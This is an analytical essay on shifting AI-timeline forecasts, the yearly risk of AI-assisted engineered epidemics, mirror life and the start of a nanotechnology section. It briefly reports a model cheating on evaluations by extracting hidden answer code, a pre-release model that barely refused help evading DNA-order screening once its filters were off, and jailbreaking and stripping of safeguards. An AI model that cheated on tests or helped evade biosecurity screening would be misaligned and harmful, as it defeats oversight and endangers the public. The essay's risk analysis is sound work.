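The forecasts behind *AI 2027* moved a long way in both directions within about a year. With Lifland's assumptions, the model published alongside *AI 2027* put a milestone slightly more demanding than the automated coder in January 2027, while the December 2025 model put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of AI's effect on research before programming is automated, partly because the earlier model had not properly allowed for diminishing returns. Slower expected growth in chips and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and other revised estimates each added about a year.

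Many newspapers reported that AI Futures Project had abandoned a confident prediction of 2027. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 had been the most likely year, and that the newspapers were comparing it with later medians. The most likely year and the median differ when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Someone could think 2027 more likely than any other year and still put the probability of a later date well above 50%.

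AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought, and new models had kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo had also lowered his threshold after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

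In August, the dates became slightly earlier again. A reader's comment on that AI Futures Project update quotes November 2028 as Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. A third author was more cautious. With his assumptions, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% because they seemed too confident.

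These medians are conditional on companies going as fast as is technically possible, as the AI Futures Project has stated explicitly since August. A treaty, a government ban or a voluntary pause would make the actual dates later. Someone who thinks governments will probably intervene could therefore accept every assumption in the model and still expect later dates.

### A simpler model

Kwa built his model to find out how much of this complexity was necessary. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while his has eight and does not use time horizons. His model starts with *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If people do only the remaining share, 1 − *f*, the same number of researchers can do 1/(1 − *f*) times as much work. At 50% automation they work twice as fast, and at 99% a hundred times as fast. Progress speeds up by less than this because research also depends on computing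 power.

The share *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. METR's note describes the slope by the growth in effective compute needed to get from 50% to 73% automation, with estimates from about 4-fold to 67-fold. If that growth is 12-fold, AI would need about 100,000 times as much effective compute to get from 50% to 99%. Kwa estimates that training computation is growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency 5-fold, so effective compute is growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold increase takes about four and a half years. The full model starts below 50% automation and assumes slower growth in computing power after 2029. Both delay 99% automation, while help from AI brings it forward. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

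Kwa made several assumptions that favour later dates, including that AI never does the last fraction of the work and that its research taste never becomes superhuman. His result is some evidence that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the more speculative parts of the AI Futures Model. He concludes that any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This is too strong, because his parameters are, as he writes, basically educated guesses. He took several of them from other timeline models, so the range of "reasonable" models may mostly reflect the opinions of a small group of people who talk to one another.

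### Ord's later and broader timeline

Toby Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038. He told Wiblin in July 2026 that he means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that has made science and technology advance at least twice as fast as before. He chose this definition because alignment has to be solved by the time such AI arrives.

Ord doubts that self-improving AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, though he thinks one is possible. The outcome depends partly on what kind of work remains. If researchers can reach superintelligence through many small adjustments to present methods, current models may be able to do much of that work, and progress could be extremely fast. Superintelligence may instead require rare new ideas, such as computing with networks of simple units, and AI has not yet shown that it can produce ideas of that kind. He also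 suspects that present models are less capable than they seem, because developers train them to give answers that users find convincing.

Ord also expects a delay between a machine becoming superintelligent and becoming competent at senior jobs. A new superintelligence would resemble an exceptionally bright graduate, who would be the best applicant for an entry-level job at Apple but a poor choice to run the company. It would lack relationships and experience of living through events. Copies could pool what they learned, but they couldn't learn from events that hadn't happened yet. Ord thinks the delay could last between six months and twenty years, depending on the job.

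Ord considers the width of the distribution more important than its median. He told Wiblin that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, and that it could well come in the late 2030s or later. Lifland's distribution in December 2025 was also very wide, with a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by the middle of 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. Quoting only the medians makes their views seem further apart than they are.

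In 2020, Ord estimated a 10% risk from AI this century, assuming an even chance that something more intelligent than humanity would arrive by 2100. His new median arrival date of 2038 implies a much higher chance of arrival by 2100, so his risk estimate would have to rise even if he thought AI was no more dangerous than before.

### Why the dates differ by decades

| Forecast | What arrives | Central date |
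|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 (AI Futures Project) | AI that replaces a company's programmers | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, spring 2026 (AI Futures Project) | The same | Mid-2030 |
| Kwa, February 2026 (METR) | AI that does 99% of AI research | 2032 |
| Ord, July 2026 (Wiblin) | AI able to take over the world and double the speed of science | 2038 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
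| LEAP experts, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Futures Project) | AI better than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Futures Project) | AI able to automate every occupation | 2116 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. A company could replace its programmers in 2030 while AI remained worse than good professionals in a few occupations until 2045. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models, including the two that score highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on tasks from the research group's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. If the best models cannot yet meet the standard of one small research organisation, AI is a long way from meeting LEAP's requirement, which covers every non-physical occupation,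 even though AI is already excellent at programming and mathematics.

The definitions also differ in how much of the delay between ability and use they include. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale at a moderate price and recognised by half the panel, whereas the automated coder only has to exist inside one company. The date of ability and the date of use both matter for existential risk. An AI could become able to seize control as soon as a laboratory has trained it, but it couldn't protect people from a pandemic until someone had used it to build detectors and produce vaccines, which could be years later.

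The remaining disagreement is about self-improvement. People who think automated research will cause an intelligence explosion expect the later milestones to follow the automated coder within a few years. Someone who doubts this, as Ord does, can agree with them about the automated coder and still expect the later milestones to take a decade or more.

A pilot study for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) now provides a little direct evidence of how much newer models speed up AI research. Researchers randomly gave participants one of two Claude models and eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed only about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Better AI clearly helps with this sort of research, but running time is very easy to measure, so an AI can try many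 changes and keep those that work.

Much of research is harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, in the AI Futures Project's August update, one author cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The disagreement about dates is therefore largely about whether skill at checkable work carries over to work that requires judgement, or whether developers will need new methods to train that judgement.

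### How recent forecasts turned out

Some forecasts have now had time to prove right or wrong. The writer Benjamin Todd scored his own and other people's predictions from the previous 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public expected too little by the widest margin. AI experts were closer but still too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the largest misses:

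| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most LEAP panellists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
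| A famous unsolved mathematical problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution by AI in September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about both tests than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was even further off. He attributes many of his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate.

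Respondents to another survey did better on some benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, they predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. They predicted 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. Epoch judged this fairly close to the actual score of 66.3%, but later corrected that score to 72.6%, which makes the forecast a substantial underestimate too. Epoch reports no large overestimates.

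Todd points out that most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI is clearer for its capabilities than for its economic effects.

*AI 2027* mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities in their scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Yet the scenario projected yearly revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. The scenario was supposed to show an unusually rapid future, so being about a third too fast is a rather good result for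 it and counts against the many people who considered it absurd.

LEAP's forecasts of time horizons are consistent with each other only if progress slows sharply after 2026. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a little more than one doubling in eight months. Reaching eight hours would take only slightly more than another doubling, but the median expert did not expect this until 2030. Progress may slow that much, but METR had already measured most of the growth expected for 2026 before the survey closed.

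The measurements have become less reliable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Time horizons also exaggerate some kinds of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Growth between 2 and 30 minutes is a poor guide to later growth, and the horizons of 2026 are well above that range.

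### Whether the misses justify earlier dates

The simplest argument for moving a long-range AGI date assumes that a fixed amount of progress remains. If someone expected in early 2026 that AGI would take 24 years, and AI is actually progressing one and a half times as fast as they assumed, it will take 16 years, so their date should move from 2050 to 2042. Something similar happened with Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, which allowed for AI's help with research. When he published it, his assumptions gave AGI in 2040. As the AI Futures Project notes, computing power and software both improved faster than he had assumed, and updating the model with the new data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

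However, the misses are not independent. If most of them came from doubting that the faster trend of 2024 would last, they are one large error repeated across several tests, and are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses. The trend may also end. Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They cannot keep expanding it at that rate once it takes up most of their computing power.

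The tests also leave out much of what the longer forecasts depend on. It is easy to build a mathematics test, and to train a model to pass it, because a computer can check the answers. A score on FrontierMath does not refute a forecast of 2050 that rests on the difficulty of judgement or on how slowly companies adopt new technology. Todd's finding about employment and economic output gives such a forecast some support.

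The forecast about unsolved mathematics is harder to dismiss because it was long-range. The median forecast from more than a thousand AI researchers was that such a problem would take about thirty years to solve, and OpenAI announced a solution in less than two. Proofs are checkable too, but many people had thought that solving a famous problem would require original insight, which was expected to be one of the slower abilities for AI to develop. Similar researchers gave the 2047 and 2116 dates in the table above, so it seems reasonable to trust those dates less and to move them earlier.

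How far to move them is a matter of judgement. Shifting the LEAP median by five to ten years would be a moderate response, especially as the panel answered before the mathematical results of September. The evidence doesn't yet justify adopting the model-builders' dates, which would require confidence that progress in judgement will follow progress in programming. Forecasters have also reacted to recent news before and then reversed themselves. FutureSearch compared the published dates of well-known forecasters and found that most moved them earlier between 2023 and 2025, and that several of the most prominent then moved them later during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again a few months afterwards.

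### Three illustrative timelines

The calculations in the following sections need definite dates for a single milestone. The most useful milestone for comparing risks is the arrival of an AI that could take control from humanity if its goals were bad, or protect humanity from most other dangers if its goals were good. This is close to Ord's transformative AI. The other forecasts concern different milestones, so the early and late timelines below are only loosely based on their dates.

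| Timeline | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 2030 |
| Middle | 15% | 55% | 75% | 90% | 2038 |
| Late | 5% | 20% | 40% | 80% | About 2058 |

The early timeline is roughly what someone would believe if they accepted the AI Futures Project's approach and expected no deliberate slowdown. Its median is somewhat later than Kokotajlo's date for AI that matches top experts, and about the same as Lifland's date for the automated coder. The middle timeline uses Ord's median and rounded guesses for the other probabilities. The late timeline uses the LEAP experts' answers, multiplied as above, and a guess for 2030.

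A person with the late timeline still thinks there is a 20% chance that such an AI arrives by 2040, while a person with the early timeline puts the chance at 80%.

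## The yearly risk from synthetic biology and how AI is changing it

To estimate the risk from engineered pathogens before machine intelligence arrives, we need to know the risk per year. Researchers have produced several yearly estimates since 2025, mainly to assess whether AI models could help someone start an epidemic. Forecasters typically put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.2% or 0.3% a year, and expect it to rise several-fold if AI becomes good at helping people in the laboratory. The yearly chance of extinction is far lower. It depends mostly on how likely such an epidemic is to kill everyone, and there is very little evidence about that.

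### What raises the risk and what holds it down

Biological tools are getting cheaper, and more people know how to use them. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) quotes an estimate that American universities alone awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers how AI could add to the danger by identifying pathogens able to cause an epidemic, teaching laboratory skills, and helping to plan an attack without getting caught. He also distinguishes between spreading existing skills to more people and extending what the most skilled people can do. For example, a chatbot that coaches a student through standard techniques spreads existing skills, while a system that helps an expert design something worse than any known pathogen makes a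 new kind of disaster possible. Most of the evidence so far is about coaching beginners.

Several things limit the risk. Making a virus is difficult, and very few of the people who could do it want to kill strangers. Righetti guesses that about one in three million of the most qualified people would try in a given year. Many companies that make DNA to order check their customers and the sequences they request. AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters to block such requests. Police may discover a plot, and public health agencies may contain an outbreak.

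The experts Righetti interviewed compared these defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and an attacker must get through all of them. The effects of weakening two defences multiply, so an AI that helped with both laboratory work and planning would raise the risk by more than the sum of the increases from each kind of help alone.

### The 2025 expert forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

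The institute then described thirteen abilities that AI might acquire and asked how each would change the estimate. One was matching the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI could do that. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

Most of the experts expected AI to acquire these abilities between 2030 and 2040. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched a group of top virologists in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk for 2028 had risen to 1.5%.

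A different panel, surveyed after o3's result, did not accept this and still put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, even for a slightly broader event. The 2025 experts thought a model with this score was years away, so they probably pictured one that was also much better than o3 at everything else. A model that passes the test early, without those other abilities, is less dangerous. I suspect this explains the difference. The 1.5% is better understood as an estimate of the risk if AI really were as useful to an attacker as a skilled virologist.

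The median expert in the survey put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. Developers would have to keep their leading models private and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering forbidden questions), and the major economies would have to require DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would prevent about nine-tenths of the increase in risk.

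This is encouraging, but the measures would be hard to put in place. Anyone who can download a model can remove its safeguards, so the estimate holds only if no developer openly releases a dangerous model. Screening laws would have to cover many countries. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes gaps in American rules on AI safety, DNA screening and risky research. Much of the protection currently depends on what companies choose to do.

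### A model of lone attackers

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, reached similar figures by a different method. He considered only attacks by one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. His model multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who could do so without being stopped, the share who would try, and the chance that a release would start an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%.

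With these assumptions, about 89,000 people worldwide could make a virus today, and the chance that one of them starts an epidemic is 0.15% a year. Righetti then supposes that AI lets another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it produces workable attack plans. The number of people who could make a virus rises to 981,000, and the yearly risk rises to about 1%.

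In this scenario, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are ordinary graduates. Righetti thinks they are less likely to attempt an attack than the few specialists who can already make a virus, though he assumes that AI would make graduates more likely to try, since people seldom attempt what they expect to fail at. These rates of attempt affect the result as much as laboratory skills, which researchers have worked hard to measure. There is little evidence for any of the rates, because no lone attacker has ever started an epidemic.

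These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% for the present risk and 0.15% to 13% with AI's help. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% for the present risk and 0.6% with AI's help.

Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people, while the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is 100,000. But his 90% range for the death toll runs from 100,000 to 10 million, so nearly all of his epidemics would also pass the higher threshold. Lone attackers would then account for about half of the experts' 0.3%, and the rest would presumably come from states, larger groups and laboratory accidents.

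### What happened when beginners used AI in a laboratory

Test scores and expert guesses don't show whether AI can help a beginner do physical laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to find out, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About half could use the internet and the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and the rest could use only the internet.

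Participants used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that resembled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these tasks made up the core series of steps. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes in either group, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform beginners' abilities, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

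AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

The trial's design makes it hard to say whether real attackers would do better or worse. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask people for help.

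### How forecasters responded to the trial

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Superforecasters were the most accurate, predicting 8% and 16%. The virologists knew the most about the work but were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, possibly because they had forgotten how difficult it was to learn.

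The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After they learned the results, the median estimate among the 65 who answered both surveys fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

This is a small change for a result that surprised most of the forecasters, but it makes sense if beginners are only one source of the risk. The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. They put the yearly risk in that case at 0.7%, so this fivefold improvement in beginners' success would only about double the risk they gave if AI still made little difference. If half of the people with AI succeeded, the forecasters put the risk at 1.3%.

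Forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the original survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. Most did not expect AI to become much more helpful soon. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with the models of 2026, and 11% if it repeated the trial in 2030.

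### Bad advice from the 2025 models

Those forecasts for future trials may be too low. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a new analysis of the trial, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It looked closely at one of the core tasks, which began with choosing the right materials and a suitable method. Participants could do this step entirely on a computer, so AI should have been most useful here.

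The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them (about 21%) completed the task, which suggested that most had failed because they lacked practical skill. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 people had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The 12 successes were 41% of this smaller group.

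The 41% probably overestimates what everyone could have done with good advice, because people who noticed that the AI was wrong, or asked it better questions, may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, wrong advice clearly caused many of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Better advice should raise the success rate, but a new trial is needed to measure by how much.

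Jia and colleagues, who are also at SecureBio, argue more generally that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence, because people can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years, but they think the simplest forms of misuse don't require that skill. The trial provides some evidence against this argument, since about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks even with everything supplied. But the risk depends on how many people succeed, and nine near-beginners completed the sequence in eight weeks, five of them without AI.

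SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, found that OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6% for human experts. This was about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's score. The new model did worse than earlier ones on some other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no sudden jump in ability.

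SecureBio's more worrying finding was that when testers switched off the separate filters on an early version, the model itself seldom refused to help with evading DNA-order screening. OpenAI corrected this before release, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. Outside testing worked as intended in this case, but the experts' estimate of 0.4% with safeguards depends on someone catching every such gap in every leading model.

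AI may also reduce the need for laboratory skill. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which Sequitur Research simulated how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself. If automated laboratories became common and accepted work from anyone, a beginner's lack of skill would no longer offer much protection.

Trained scientists may matter more than beginners. The five worrying biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 all involved scientists, according to Gounder. Scientists can recognise bad advice and have more to gain from good advice. The Active Site trial does not show how much AI would help them.

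The present risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths still seems fairly estimated at 0.3% a year. The disappointing trial was a reason to lower that estimate, but the better advice from 2026 models is a reason to raise it again. If AI becomes good at teaching laboratory skills and safeguards are weak, an estimate of 1% to 1.5% a year seems reasonable.

### From an epidemic to extinction

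A hundred thousand deaths would be a terrible disaster, but they would amount to about one person in 83,000 worldwide. COVID-19 killed many times that number without threatening humanity's survival. Even Righetti's upper figure of 10 million deaths is about 0.1% of the world's population.

To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to infect almost everyone and kill almost everyone it infected. If one infected 99% of people and killed 99% of those infected, about 2% of humanity, or some 165 million people, would survive. In the 2022 forecasting tournament (the XPT), extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, or about one person in 1.7 million.

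Extinction would also require that almost nobody had natural resistance. The pathogen would have to infect people on remote islands, in isolated communities and on ships at sea, who would have strong reasons to refuse visitors once they heard the news. Vaccines, treatments and protective equipment would have to fail or come too late. A pathogen could also cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone, if the survivors could never rebuild civilisation. That condition is less demanding, but even a plague that killed 99% of humanity would leave about as many people as now live in Germany.

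Extinction may still be possible, because the limits that natural selection puts on pathogens need not apply to designed ones. But to get the yearly risk of extinction, we have to multiply the yearly risk of an epidemic by the fraction of epidemics that would cause extinction, which is small and very uncertain. The table gives the chance of extinction from 2027 to 2100 for several values of this fraction, assuming the yearly risk of an epidemic stays constant.

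| Share of epidemics that cause extinction | Epidemic risk of 0.3% a year | Epidemic risk of 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.2% | 10.5% |

AI's estimated effect, the difference between the two columns, is a factor of about five, but the choice of row changes the result by a factor of a thousand. Another trial of beginners, however well designed, would do little to show whether biology is a serious extinction risk, because it would only help in choosing between the columns.

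If the yearly chance of an epidemic stays at 0.3%, the XPT biology experts' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 implies that roughly 1 in 20 epidemics would cause extinction, and the superforecasters' 0.01% implies about 1 in 2,000. The forecasters probably did not reason this way. One in 20 seems very high for the kind of epidemic that Righetti describes.

The experts probably had a different kind of event in mind. They gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, or about 83 million people at today's population. A constant risk of 0.3% a year gives about a 20% chance of at least one epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in that time. If both estimates described the same events, about half of those epidemics would have to kill at least eight times as many people as Righetti's upper figure. That is hard to believe of lone attackers using known viruses,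 but less so of a state weapons programme or of pathogens that only future technology could produce. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion on biological weapons, while Righetti's lone attackers have at most $1 million.

AI that coaches beginners mainly makes ordinary epidemics more frequent, while AI that helps experts discover or design new pathogens could also make each epidemic more likely to be extreme. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths from lone attackers rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if AI helps with laboratory work and planning, and to 50,000 if it also helps to find new viruses. Help with discovery probably raises the risk of extinction much more than coaching does, although there is far less evidence about such help.

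Spreading the century estimates evenly over the period gives yearly rates of extinction or existential catastrophe to compare with those for AI. The superforecasters' figure becomes about 0.00013% a year, and the biology experts' about 0.013%. Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics becomes about 0.034%. The highest rate is about 260 times the lowest. The risk is also unlikely to be the same every year, because the most dangerous technologies may not exist yet.

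### Mirror life

Scientists have recently begun to debate one such technology, mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be an organism, most likely a bacterium, with all of these molecules reversed. It does not exist, but Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) say in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create it in the next 10 to 30 years.

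The immune system recognises many threats by the shape of their molecules, so it might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The organisms that normally control bacteria might also be unable to attack it. In the worst case, mirror bacteria could spread unchecked through the environment and the human body (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*).

This would remove some of the obstacles to extinction described above. A virus that passes between people can't reach those who avoid all contact with outsiders, but a bacterium that lived in soil and water might. If it also infected crops and animals, isolated survivors could starve. If mirror life would behave this way, it is a more plausible cause of extinction than an ordinary epidemic.

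Scientists disagree about how dangerous an escape of mirror bacteria would be. One expert Cara consulted was terrified that it would end humanity. Another did not take the threat seriously, because nobody has come close to making such an organism. That is a good reason to expect no danger this year, but it doesn't affect how bad an escape would be in 2050. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, gave Cara a stronger reason for doubt when he pointed out that nobody knows whether mirror bacteria could survive or compete outside a controlled laboratory. They might struggle to feed themselves, for example, since most nutrients in nature have the ordinary handedness.

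There is more agreement about what to do. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, says almost everyone considers creating mirror life a very bad idea (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Several of the scientists who first warned about mirror bacteria had hoped to make them, so they had professional reasons to want the danger to be small.

Preventing the creation of mirror life is difficult because related research is valuable. Individual mirror molecules could make useful medicines, and they cannot reproduce. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) separates work on these molecules from the creation of self-sufficient mirror cells. But progress with the molecules could make it easier to build a cell, so governments would have to decide at what point to stop the research. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*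 (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting early on measures that take a long time, such as laws and treaties, and considers countermeasures only a limited fallback.

An attack with an ordinary virus could happen this year, but nobody can release a mirror bacterium until someone has built one. The yearly risk from mirror life is therefore close to zero now and could rise sharply sometime between about 2036 and 2056. On the early timeline for machine intelligence, with a median of 2030, capable AI would probably arrive before that period. On the late timeline, with a median of about 2058, mirror life would probably become possible first, though AI still well short of human ability could speed up the research.

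## Whether advanced nanotechnology could come before machine intelligence

Scientists disagree about whether advanced nanotechnology is possible at all, and very few people have tried to forecast when it might arrive. For mirror life, by contrast, scientists can give a rough range of dates. The few existing guesses about nanotechnology suggest that machine intelligence will probably come first. If so, nanotechnology adds little to the risk humanity faces before AI arrives, and most of its danger comes afterwards.

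### What would count as advanced nanotechnology

The US government uses "nanotechnology" for almost any work on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, including carbon nanotubes and other new materials. In *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy found arguments that machinery for building things molecule by molecule could cause a global catastrophe, but knew of no such arguments about other kinds of nanotechnology.

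The idea of such machinery comes mainly from the engineer Eric Drexler, who described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). He imagines a "nanofactory" about the size of a desktop printer. Inside, vast numbers of tiny devices follow instructions in a data file to hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points. Larger devices then join these parts into bigger ones. *Nanosystems* proposes that such a factory could make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

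A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device that placed a million atoms a second would place 10¹⁰ in 10,000 seconds, so a factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices to assemble the kilogram in that time. Nobody could make that many one at a time, so the machinery would have to make more machinery. Drexler argues that a nanofactory could build another nanofactory.

Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, uses a less demanding definition. The technology must make a wide range of high-performance products for at most $1,000 a kilogram and produce its own weight in three days or less. Even if that took the full three days, a kilogram of factories that made only more factories would grow to a tonne in a month. At the speed in *Nanosystems*, this would take a little over a day.

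### The dispute over whether it is possible

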